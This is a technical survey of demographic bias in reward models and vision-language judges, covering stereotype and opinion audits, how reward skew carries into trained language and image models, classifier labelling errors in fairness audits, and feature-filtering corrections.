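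Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured stereotypes about professions, and none significantly favoured the opposite of either. For race, seven favoured the stereotypes and seven disfavoured them, so the leading models' avoidance of racial stereotypes does not hold for reward models in general.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduces some stereotypes better than others. Developers may have put more effort into racial and religious slurs than into assumptions about nurses and engineers, but the audit doesn't examine the training data. In a separate safety test in the same study, four of the five leading models were worst at distinguishing safe answers from unsafe ones when the harm was discrimination, which fits the idea that discrimination gets less attention.

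Another gender test, WinoGender, gave quite different results. It contains sentences about people at work that differ only in a pronoun. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher 73% of the time, while another leading model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the female version higher 65% of the time. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference. Yet on StereoSet, ArmoRM-8B favored gender stereotypes 67% of the time, the most of the five models. A reward model can therefore score "he" and "she" about equally and still give a higher score to a sentence that describes a woman in a stereotypical way.

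A reward model can also avoid stereotypes by giving less weight to the context. Four of the five leading models scored a relevant but stereotypical sentence above an unrelated one in 87% to 95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, scored the unrelated sentence higher in 56% of pairs, and it also avoided stereotypes most strongly. If a chatbot used this model to select answers, users might get fewer stereotypes but more irrelevant text.

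However, this finding depends on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B preferred the relevant sentence, as the other models did. Its preference for anti-stereotypes fell from 59% to 45%, so it now slightly favored stereotypes. An audit that uses only one prompt template can therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

Elle's 2025 audit of seven older reward models found no shared pattern. It included questions from BBQ, a test in which the context may not contain the answer. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text includes a confession by one of them. Some of the reward models leaned towards stereotyped answers and others towards "unknown".

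### Whether a better benchmark score means less bias

A developer choosing a reward model will often look at its score on RewardBench. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared their own results with these scores for the 24 models that had a RewardBench score. In the table, 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Result compared with RewardBench score | All 24 models | The 13 dedicated reward models |
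|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Avoiding stereotypes overall | 0.14 | 0.74 |

Higher-ranked models avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but rank is a poor predictor of gender stereotyping, and neither gender correlation was statistically significant. For the dedicated reward models, the correlation for professions was 0.51, also not significant with so few models. The benchmark score had almost no correlation with the size of the gender gap on WinoGender (−0.09).

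Even the results for race and religion come mostly from differences between model families, such as those built on Llama 3 and those built on Mistral. Within a family, benchmark score was no longer associated with bias, so a developer choosing between two reward models from the same family can't assume that the higher-ranked one will be less biased. The differences between families might come from what the base models had already learned, or from training data, which models in a family often share.

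### Whose opinions the scores match

Most people would usually agree on the better answer in a stereotype test, but they often wouldn't on questions about politics or personal values. For those questions, auditors check which groups' opinions a reward model matches.

Elle's 2025 audit used 493 questions from US opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how far they were from a group's actual answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a question with N ordered answers, the match is

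1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other.

Suppose 20% of a group choose "agree", 30% "unsure" and 50% "disagree". If a reward model scores these answers 1, 0 and 0, its scores imply percentages of about 58, 21 and 21, which gives a match of 0.67. A reward model that scores all three answers equally gets 0.85. A high match can therefore mean that a reward model's scores reflect a group's views, or just that the scores barely differ between answers.

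The seven reward models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political views were among those they matched worst. The measure may contribute to this order, since a reward model with fairly even scores will come closest to groups whose members disagree.

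Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* by using people's actual choices between answers. Their data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and more than 1,500 people around the world. For nine reward models, they calculated how often the model and the user agreed on which of two answers was better, then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's.

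| Attribute | Gap across the nine reward models, in percentage points | Reward models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |

Religion has the largest gaps, but they can't be compared fairly with the others because the highest and lowest rates differ more by chance when there are more groups or the groups are smaller. If a reward model agreed equally well with every group and each measured rate had a random error of about 3 points, the expected gap would be about 5 points with three groups and about 9 with ten. In one reward model, a gap of 10.1 points between religions was not statistically significant. Ethnicity gives the most consistent result, with a significant difference in all nine reward models. However,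 the tests count comparisons rather than people, and one person's choices are likely to resemble each other, so the tests may overstate some of the significance.

The same data suggest why agreement differs. Black participants, for example, put more weight than others on creativity, diversity and personalisation in a chatbot's answers. A reward model trained mostly on other groups' choices could fail to reflect these preferences.

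Li and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour particular groups' views. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then had the reward models score the answers. Answers written as someone from the US averaged −5.30, and those written as someone from Latin America and the Caribbean averaged −6.10. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33 and Buddhist ones −7.23. Because language models wrote the answers, the scores may reflect how well a model imitates each group. A clumsy or exaggerated imitation could score lower whatever opinion it expressed.

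### Asking a reward model to take a group's view

If a reward model matches some groups' views poorly, a simple remedy would be to tell it whose view to take. Elle tried this for 180 groups in the 2025 audit, using three kinds of prompt. The first added a short description of a person, such as "I was born as a female." The second told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the third added a survey question about the person's background with the answer filled in.

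The prompts changed the scores only slightly, and in most cases the reward models matched a group better without them. The prompts didn't reliably reduce stereotyping either. Two reward models favoured stereotypes more often after most of the prompts, while another favoured them less often.

This result covers only seven reward models from 2024 or earlier, which developers had trained to output a score, not to follow instructions about whose view to take. A current language model that writes out its reasoning before judging might follow such a prompt better. It might also rely on a caricature of the group, as in the role-played answers, so an auditor would still have to compare its judgements with those of real members.

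### Whether the skew reaches the language model

None of these dialect, phrase, stereotype or opinion audits trained a language model with the reward models they tested. They show what training would encourage, but other studies are needed to show what a language model learns.

Two studies from 2024 examined language models that had already been through preference training. According to Li and colleagues, Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after such training and found that it improved performance unequally for people in different parts of the world. Hofmann and colleagues, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied prejudice against speakers of AAL. According to Elle's summary of their findings, preference-trained models can be covertly prejudiced against the dialect without being openly so.

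Both findings are consistent with a biased reward, but neither separates its effect from other causes. Mire and colleagues point out that prejudice remaining after training may come from the original web text, and that preference training may only hide it. The later dialect audits by Mire and colleagues and by Elle examined reward models directly, but evidence linking dialect bias in a particular reward model to a particular language model is still missing.

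There is good evidence that a political slant in the reward carries over to the language models trained with it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from separate criteria, including one for conservative arguments and one for liberal arguments. They raised the weight on the conservative criterion, lowered the weight on the liberal one by the same amount, and used the new reward to choose the best of several answers to each question. They then fine-tuned three language models on the chosen answers. All three became more conservative, even on political topics that were not in the training data. The questions, candidate answers and training method stayed the same, so the change in the reward must have caused the shift.

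Gaebler and colleagues also trained reward models on preference labels with a built-in gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, but a reward built from explicit criteria passed much less of it on to the trained language model. The researchers chose the bias, as in the video experiment by Cai and colleagues, so it may have been stronger than that of ordinary raters.

Demir and colleagues come closest to the full experiment with an existing reward model. The Skywork model they audited scores answers slightly higher when they match the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 10,000 prompts about topics other than people, then trained it with the Skywork model. The prompts in this second stage came in pairs that differed only in race or gender and called for the same answer, such as requests for cooking instructions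 from a Black user and a white user.

After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the language model gave better answers overall but treated the groups less equally. In yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the gap between groups grew. Three other language models, acting as judges, also rated its written answers lower on equal treatment. They checked for differences in advice, tone and assumed competence, and for unprompted remarks about race or gender. Each judge saw only one answer and had to estimate how it would differ for the other group, so these ratings are less direct than a side-by-side comparison.

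Another test links the change to the reward. Demir and colleagues took answers written for one group, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and scored them under the other group's prompt. Before GRPO, the swapped answers scored almost the same as answers written for the other group, but afterwards they scored lower. The language model had learned to tailor its answers to the group in the prompt, which is what the bonus encourages.

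Some of the change may have another explanation. The language model started out unhelpful, and short or vague answers leave little room for unequal treatment, so any reward that led to fuller answers might have widened the gap. Demir and colleagues also tried rewards that compare the answers to both prompts in a pair, and these produced about the same quality with less bias. Better answers therefore don't have to be this unequal. But such rewards would reduce bias from any source, so they don't prove that Skywork caused the bias.

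The experiment's setup also made bias more likely. Every training prompt mentioned race or gender, whereas most real prompts mention neither, and the KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001). A developer with more varied prompts and a stronger penalty might see a smaller effect. The experiment covers one reward model and one small language model, so its results may not carry over to a large commercial chatbot.

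For dialect, the missing experiment would follow the design that worked for video. A research team could train two reward models from one base model. The first would learn from ordinary preference pairs, each included twice, and the second from the same pairs with one copy of each translated into AAL by people who speak it. If the second reward model judged both dialects equally well, the team could train copies of one language model with each reward model, keeping β and everything else the same.

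AAL speakers would write the test prompts and rate the answers without knowing which language model produced them. They would check whether each answer is correct, refuses a reasonable request, or reveals private information such as a partner's PIN. Each question would also have a version in mainstream English. If the first language model gave AAL users worse answers and the second narrowed that gap, the likely cause would be the reward model's poorer judgement of AAL.

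## Vision-language models as judges, and whether they can judge fairness

Image and video pipelines use vision-language models (VLMs) for two jobs. ByteDance and Qwen train generators on scores from VLMs. Cai and colleagues use VLMs to label the people in finished videos, so they can measure whether training changed who appears. If a VLM is biased, a generator trained on its scores can learn the bias, and an audit that relies on its labels can miss a real change or report one that never happened.

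### MJ-Bench and the case for VLM judges

An early argument that VLMs give fairer training feedback came from MJ-Bench (Chen et al., 2024), a benchmark that compared 21 judges. Six were small scoring models (CLIP, BLIP-2, PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor), eleven were open VLMs, and four were commercial VLMs that newer models have since replaced (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus).

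The bias test covers 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. For each occupation, it crosses three age groups, six races, three genders, five nationalities and four religions, which gives 1,080 combinations. For each field of study, it crosses only age, race and gender, which gives 54. The team took starting pictures from an existing gender-bias dataset and from Stable Diffusion XL, then edited them to produce the variations. An edited picture can show someone's nationality or religion only through things like clothing, so some variations probably rely on stereotyped dress.

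Averaging the published results by type of judge gives the following percentages on the three measures defined earlier, where higher means more even scoring.

| Type of judge | Number tested | Pairwise accuracy | NDS | GES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scoring models | 6 | 52.4 | 77.3 | 87.4 |
| Open VLMs | 11 | 56.4 | 63.8 | 83.7 |
| Commercial VLMs | 4 | 64.5 | 76.0 | 89.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that VLMs give more accurate feedback about bias, which they attribute to the models' stronger reasoning. The commercial VLMs lead on two of the three measures, but the open VLMs only slightly outperform the small scoring models on pairwise accuracy and do worse on the other two measures. Pairwise accuracy also varies far more among individual open VLMs, from 25% to 84%, than between the group averages.

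Even the VLMs' lead in pairwise accuracy may come from the format of their scores. This measure counts two pictures as treated equally if their scores differ by less than a threshold. A VLM that scores in whole numbers from 0 to 10 will often give two pictures the same score, but PickScore, which outputs decimals, almost never will. PickScore had the lowest pairwise accuracy of the six small models, at 31%. It also separated good pictures from bad ones by the widest margin in another of the benchmark's tests, so the differences between its scores would exceed a fixed threshold more often, regardless of who was pictured. An appendix describes rescaling all scores to run from −1 to 1, which makes judges easier to compare but can bring the mean close to zero, where GES and NDS stop working.

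Another problem is that the judges had to score how likely the person in the picture was to have a given occupation, whereas a training reward scores how well the picture fits a prompt. Employment statistics are relevant to the first question but not the second, so a judge could be even-handed on one and not on the other.

### What happened after tuning on each judge

Chen and colleagues also tested the judges by fine-tuning six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO, each on a different judge's feedback. People then ranked the six models' pictures for 100 bias prompts from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

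| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | NDS | Average rank after tuning | Votes for best picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 82.5 | 2.10 | 21.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 55.0 | 77.9 | 2.21 | 19.3% |
| Gemini Ultra | 55.6 | 75.3 | 2.44 | 16.2% |
| GPT-4V | 79.0 | 80.4 | 2.57 | 16.8% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 25.4 | 69.6 | 2.70 | 14.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.7 | 65.6 | 2.86 | 11.6% |

HPSv2.1, a CLIP-style scorer, came second, ahead of three of the four commercial VLMs. The judges' ranking after tuning follows NDS fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.83) but barely correlates with pairwise accuracy (0.14). Six judges are too few for a firm conclusion, but VLMs as a whole beat the small models only on pairwise accuracy, so the experiment gives little evidence that this advantage helps in tuning.

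The good result for HPSv2.1 is surprising, because optimising for HPS turned most non-White people White in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues. Both results can be right, because the evaluators saw only one picture per prompt from each generator, and a bias such as drawing nearly every doctor as a White man shows up only across many pictures. The ranking also left out the untuned generator, so it can't show whether any of the six judges made Stable Diffusion fairer.

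When InternVL-Chat 1.5 was shown two pictures together and asked which fitted the prompt, it was right 76% of the time if the better picture came first and 35% of the time if it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat was more accurate when the better picture came second. Feedback from such comparisons partly reflects the order of the pictures, so a developer who uses a VLM to compare pairs should show each pair in both orders.

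### Newer judges

A judge also has to look at the picture, and *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested whether 26 VLMs do. The VLMs scored written answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 10, then scored the same answers again with the image replaced by a black rectangle or an unrelated picture. The score should have dropped, ideally to 1, because the judge could no longer check the answer against the original image. The table shows how much of the possible drop occurred.

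| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 16% |

An answer that GPT-5.1 first scored 9 would still get about 7.5 on average without a picture to check it against. Reasoning before the verdict helped, increasing the score drop for a black image from 54% to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

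The test doesn't cover demographics, and it uses written answers, not generated pictures. But the same weakness could affect both jobs described here. A VLM that relies on the text could score a picture of a doctor by how closely it matches a stereotype of doctors. In an audit, it could label an unclear figure as a man because the question mentions a doctor. Auditors can reduce that risk by asking the VLM about the person without showing it the prompt.

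Developers can also train a VLM for a narrower task. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) introduces a reward model with 4.2 billion parameters that scores how well pictures reflect unstated cultural norms. On 3,323 difficult pairs, it matched the human preference 80.5% of the time. It outputs a score without writing any text and takes 0.21 seconds per evaluation, about a tenth of the time taken by judges that write out an answer, so it is fast enough to use in training. The benchmark measures agreement with people about cultural detail, so a model could do well on it and still score younger or lighter-skinned people higher within every culture.

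### Which visual cues move a VLM's judgement of a person

Most audits of image reward models look at race and gender. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) found in *StylisticBias* that other features had more influence on six open VLMs. They generated 500 faces with Google's Imagen 4, then used an image editor to make about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time, such as glasses, a beard or clothes. After dropping edits that were hard to see or made little sense, they had 15,726 pictures.

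For each picture, the VLMs chose between a favourable and an unfavourable word in 25 pairs, such as "wealthy" or "poor" and "honest" or "fraudulent". Each VLM answered every question 12 times, with the options in different orders. The table shows the gap in the share of favourable answers between the groups treated best and worst. The gaps are calculated from the standard deviations in the paper, which give only a range for the gap when there are more than two groups.

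| Attribute | Groups | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 16 to 18 |
| Body type | 3 | 15 to 17 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 8 to 12 |
| Gender | 2 | 6 |

Older and heavier people got fewer favourable answers. These comparisons use different faces, so part of any gap may come from how Imagen draws each group, although all the prompts specified the same neutral expression and lighting.

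The edits are better controlled because each one allows a comparison of the same face before and after the change. Clothing had the largest effect. Worn or distressed clothes shifted the answers by a median of 17 points and formal clothes by 12. Facial hair, make-up and glasses each raised the share of favourable answers by about 4 points, while piercings made almost no difference. About 15 of the 34 edits produced nearly 80% of the total change.

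Kolli and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the clothing result, which is that the edited pictures show the whole body while the originals show only the head and shoulders. Even plain casual clothes raised the share of favourable answers for older people by 10 points, and some of that increase may come from the wider view. A set of full-body pictures in neutral clothes would show how much.

The effects were largest when the question concerned appearance or status. Averaged over all edits, the share of "stylish" answers rose by 24 percentage points and "wealthy" by 11, while "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" hardly changed. Professional clothes raised favourable answers by 17 points for heavier people but only 9 for thin people, so the measured gap between body types depends on clothing.

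None of these questions is used as a training reward, but ByteDance's rewards for Seedream 3.0 also come from a VLM's answers to questions about a picture, and many prompts ask for someone "professional" or "elegant". If age and clothing influence those answers more than race and gender do, an audit that counts only race and gender could pass a generator that has stopped drawing older and heavier people. Faces became younger in the fine-tuning experiment by Mannering and colleagues, which suggests that auditors should count age as well.

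### How accurate the labels are

To measure whether a generator is fair, an auditor usually needs a demographic label for each person pictured. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked seven gender detectors against human labels. Three image generators made 6,000 pictures from 100 prompts that didn't mention gender, and two people labelled each picture by hand.

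| Detector | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, keeping only confident labels | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% |
| CLIP with an option for uncertain cases | 96.5% | 37.4% |

Every detector misclassified women more often than men. If a generator drew 70 men and 30 women, Face++ would report about 24 women. The detector can therefore account for part of an apparent skew towards men.

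A detector also has to recognise when a picture can't be labelled. In about 12% of the pictures, people couldn't tell the gender of the main subject because there was no visible face, more than one person or nobody. CLIP gave all of these a gender. The version that keeps only confident labels removed nearly all of them, but it also removed 81% of the clear pictures. Its estimate of the gender imbalance in Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the least biased of the three generators, was 27% too high, which made that generator look like the second most biased.

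An accurate overall estimate can also hide errors on individual prompts. MiVOLO's estimates of each generator's overall imbalance were within 3% of the truth, but its errors for individual prompts were about twice as large as FairFace's for two of the three generators. Lyu and colleagues built a better detector by combining face detection, cropping and CLIP, and its overall estimates were within 1.3%. They designed it after studying mistakes on these same 6,000 pictures, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

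Race and age are harder to label than gender. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs and CLIP on 1,000 generated pictures that ten annotators had labelled. CLIP identified gender correctly in 87% of the pictures, race in 71% and age group in 38%. A small InternVL model made no mistakes on gender and reached 82% on age, but only 74% on race. Fine-tuning it on FairFace, a collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy to 99% on race and 95% on age.

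The 99% figure covers only White, Black, East Asian and South Asian people. Luo and colleagues left out Latino people because the term covers people of varied appearance, and there is no Middle Eastern group. Using fewer, more distinct groups makes labelling easier, but an auditor can't see what happens to people outside those groups.

### The human check behind VideoBiasEval

Cai and colleagues compared their VLM labels with the judgements of three researchers on 400 videos. The correlations given earlier, 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, are between the VLMs and people. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 for gender and 0.78 for ethnicity, which it presents as agreement among the human annotators. These values show that people could label the videos consistently.

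The human majority and the VLMs gave the same gender for 99% of the videos and the same ethnicity for 83%. Cai and colleagues attribute many of the ethnicity disagreements to faces that appear for only a few frames, which the VLMs caught and people missed. The annotators' task was to verify whether a video showed the attribute in its prompt, and knowing the expected answer can make people agree more than they otherwise would.

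The check covers the gender results better than the ethnicity results. The study measured ethnicity on videos whose prompts named no group, and nearly everyone in those videos was White. The checked sample was far more diverse, with a Simpson's index of 0.745, compared with 0.13 or less for the four released generators. It must have come largely from prompts that named an ethnic group. A VLM's error rate could be quite different on a set where 374 of 420 videos show White people.

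Labelling errors matter for the smallest groups. The VLMs labelled five of the base model's videos as showing Black people, and none after training with either version of HPS. If the VLMs had wrongly labelled 1% of the White people as Black, about four of those five labels would be errors. People could check every video with a rare label in a few minutes to see whether any group really disappeared.

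### Rating a stereotype instead of a person

Counting people misses part of what makes a picture stereotyped, such as who is serving whom. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses VLMs to rate how strongly a picture shows a particular stereotype, from 0 to 5. Each of its 1,831 scenes has one prompt that leaves an attribute open, one that asks for the stereotype and one that asks for its opposite. Twelve people rated 300 of the pictures without knowing which prompt had produced them.

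| Stereotypes about | Pictures | Correlation of Qwen3-VL with people | Correlation of Gemma 4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, gender, profession and age | 228 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Everything else | 72 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| All | 300 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The second row includes religion, nationality, disability, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, and a second set of stereotypes about race and skin colour. The team kept that set separate because a different judge was much worse at recognising the stereotypes in it. The row is based on only 24 scenes, but the drop is statistically significant for both VLMs even when each scene counts only once.

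The human raters also agreed slightly less on these pictures, but that can't explain much of the drop. The average correlation between two raters fell only from 0.67 to 0.61, and the comparison uses the average of twelve raters, which removes most individual disagreement.

One picture came from the prompt "A person driving a golf cart to help someone on a resort path," which doesn't mention race. People gave the picture an average of 4.25 for racial stereotyping, while Qwen3-VL gave it 0. Dai and colleagues explain that people recognised the combination of a resort and a member of its service staff as a strong racial cue, and the VLM missed it.

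VLMs can also make the opposite mistake. People rated a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies 0.42 on average for gender stereotyping, since the picture contradicts the stereotype. Both VLMs gave it 4, apparently because of the trophies. Of the 100 scenes that people rated, Qwen3-VL scored the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pictures in the opposite order to people in 12, and Gemma 4 did so in 16.

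The human ratings also have limits. The raters were student volunteers from the researchers' own group, and the stereotypes come from English-language datasets that mostly reflect the United States. Different raters might not have recognised the same cue in the golf cart.

For their main results, Dai and colleagues gave the judge a simpler task, which was to choose which of two attributes a picture showed or answer "neither". Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52% of the pictures from the generator Qwen-Image, while GPT-5.4 found it in 37% of the same pictures. The two VLMs almost never gave opposite answers, but GPT-5.4 chose "neither" much more often. An auditor who used Qwen3-VL before training and GPT-5.4 afterwards would therefore report a 15-percentage-point fall in stereotyping even if the pictures were identical.

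Some attributes are hard for any judge to recognise in a picture. When prompts explicitly asked for each side of a contrast in nationality, disability, sexual orientation or socioeconomic status, the judges recognised both sides in at most 12% of cases. A low stereotype rate for these attributes doesn't show that a generator is fair, because the pictures may not reveal them.

### How a change of style can look like a disappearance

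Classifier errors can also change when a reward changes the style of the pictures. Suppose 20% of the people in a generator's pictures look Black. A classifier recognises 80% of them and wrongly labels 3% of everyone else as Black. It reports

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 18.4%.

After fine-tuning, the generator still draws Black people 20% of the time, but in a new style with stronger colours and more dramatic lighting. The classifier now recognises only half of them and reports

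0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 12.4%.

The share measured by the audit would fall by about a third, even though no people had been removed from the images. Wang and colleagues found that training with HPSv2 pushed generators towards oversaturated colours, so such a change of style is realistic.

The same classifier can also hide a group's disappearance. If Black people make up 1% of the people pictured before training, it labels 3.8% as Black, most of them wrongly. If training removes Black people completely, it still labels 3% as Black.

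An auditor who knows both error rates can undo their effect:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

Before training, the formula gives (0.184 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 20%. After training, it gives 20% again if the auditor uses the new detection rate of 50%, but 12.2% with the old rate of 80%, which is slightly worse than no correction. The auditor therefore has to measure the error rates on the trained generator's pictures.

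Estimating the classifier's detection rate takes labels made by people, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. In a random sample of 200 pictures, about 40 would show Black people, so the estimated detection rate would be roughly 50%, give or take 8 points. The corrected share of Black people could then be from about 17% to 24%. Counting the Black people in the 200 hand-labelled pictures would give an estimate at least as precise, without the classifier.

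### When the reward and the classifier share errors

The worked example assumes that style changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The risk is greater when the reward model and classifier are built on the same network, because optimisation then changes the features that determine the label.

Suppose a CLIP-style scorer gives a picture the score w · v, where v is the picture's CLIP vector. A classifier labels the person White if c · v exceeds a threshold and Black otherwise, where c points from the average vector for Black people to the average for White people. If w and c have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2, moving v by 0.5 in the direction of w raises c · v by 0.1. If c · v started less than 0.1 below the threshold, the label changes from Black to White. The changed label doesn't show whether a viewer would see a different person or only warmer light and a sharper background.

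This objection applies to the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, which used CLIP labels, but its results suggest that shared errors aren't the main explanation. Plain CLIP and PickScore both turned far fewer non-White people White than ImageReward, which isn't built on CLIP. If sharing a network with the labeller were enough to flip the labels, the effect should have been strongest for plain CLIP and strong for PickScore. Shared errors could still have made individual figures too high or too low, and relabelling the same pictures by hand would show by how much.

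A similar problem arises when one VLM both corrects a generator and evaluates the correction. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-VL rewrite prompts to avoid a known stereotype, then scored the new pictures for a combination of low stereotyping and fit to the original prompt. On a subset of 297 scenes, the score rose by 6.1 points when Qwen3-VL rated the stereotyping. When another VLM, InternVL3, rated it, the score fell by 1.9 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

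This doesn't prove that Qwen3-VL favoured its own rewrites. Average stereotyping fell in both models' ratings, by 19% in Qwen3-VL's and 14% in InternVL3's. InternVL3's ratings were low from the start, which left less room for the combined score to rise, and they matched people's ratings less well (a correlation of 0.46). The disagreement shows that a claimed improvement can depend on the choice of judge.

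Using a judge to choose test prompts can also inflate that judge's later results. Dai and colleagues kept scenes in which Qwen3-VL or Gemma 4 had found a stereotype. In a sample of these scenes, 87% leaned towards the stereotype in the pictures used to choose them, but only 61% did in new pictures, because some of the original pictures had been stereotyped by chance. Generating new pictures after choosing the scenes removes this error with little extra work.

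### Safeguards and what they leave open

A second classifier helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose two gender classifiers each mislabel 10% of pictures. If their errors are independent, both mislabel the same picture only 1% of the time, so a label they agree on is more reliable than a label from one classifier. That rate rises to 10% if they make the same mistakes, and the second classifier then adds no information.

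Unrelated classifiers are hard to find because models with different names can share components. InternVL3, which served as the outside judge for Qwen3-VL, contains a language model from the Qwen family. Two of the three VLMs that Cai and colleagues combined are also Qwen models, so an error that those two share wins the majority vote. An auditor should check which networks and training data a classifier comes from, and choose one that shares neither with the reward model. Even then, the classifier and the reward model have probably learned from similar web pictures and captions, as most networks have.

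Human labels are the best check on all of this. An auditor should sample pictures at random from the base model and the trained generator, mix them, and hide the prompt and source from the raters. This sample gives each group's overall share and the classifier's new error rates. It will contain few people from small groups, so raters should also label every picture the classifier assigned to one of those groups, plus a sample of the rest in case it missed someone.

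But human raters can share a classifier's assumptions, such as reading short hair as male. Their labels will then match the classifier's, so the correction formula will leave the count unchanged. Raters from different backgrounds may also disagree about a person's race, and averaging their labels would hide this. An auditor can report each group of raters separately, but no one can determine which raters are right about a synthetic person.

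## Ways to correct the reward and what they achieve

A developer who finds a demographic skew in a reward model may want to reward a balanced mix of people instead. A model that scores one picture at a time can't do this, because balance is a property of a set of pictures. A picture of a male doctor makes a mostly female set more balanced and a mostly male set less balanced, but it gets the same score in both.

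### Why a per-image score can't reward balance

Suppose all the pictures are equally good and a share q of them shows men. The average reward is

q × r(man) + (1 − q) × r(woman).

The average score is linear in q, so it is highest when every picture shows a man or when every picture shows a woman, unless the line is flat and every mix gets the same score. A per-image score can therefore only favour one group or be neutral, and at the optimum a neutral score leaves the base model's mix unchanged.

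A reward bonus for the rarer group can produce balance, but only if the developer matches its size to the prompt and to β, the weight of the KL penalty. If a base model draws men for 90% of doctors and β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, for pictures of women produces equal numbers of men and women. With the same bonus, 90% of the doctors are women at β = 0.05, and 88% are still men at β = 1. If the base model draws women for 88% of nurses, the same bonus for women raises their share to over 98% at β = 0.1.

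A developer can avoid choosing a bonus for every prompt by trying to make the per-image score neutral, or by letting each image's score depend on the others in its set.

### Removing demographic directions from the features

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* makes CLIP-based rewards more neutral by removing the directions that a linear probe links to race and gender. It replaces each picture's feature vector v with

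v' = (I − UUᵀ)v.

The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the demographic directions, and I is the identity matrix. The formula subtracts from v the part that lies along those directions. The developer fits the probe once, on labelled pictures, and needs no labels while the generator trains.

For example, suppose a reward model has two features, the first of which measures sharpness. Its score is 0.2 × (first feature) + 0.1 × (second feature), and it has one demographic direction, u = (0.6, 0.8).

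| Picture | v | v' | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (2.6, 1.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Woman | (2.0, 1.0) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The same woman, sharper | (3.0, 1.0) | (1.44, −1.08) | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The first two pictures differ only along u, so the filter makes their scores equal. That removes a gap of 0.2, which at β = 0.1 would have raised the share of men from 60% to 92%. But the filter also weakens the reward for quality. Making the woman's picture sharper used to add 0.20 to its score and now adds 0.08, because sharpness partly overlaps with the demographic direction. This loss may be small in practice, since image quality stayed about the same in the experiments when measured with other reward models.

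The filter can also leave some of the skew behind. A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the labels, which may not be the direction of the average difference between the groups. If the cosine between the two is 0.8, the average difference keeps 60% of its length after the probe's direction is projected out. Even when the groups' average scores are equal, a group whose scores vary more still gains from training.

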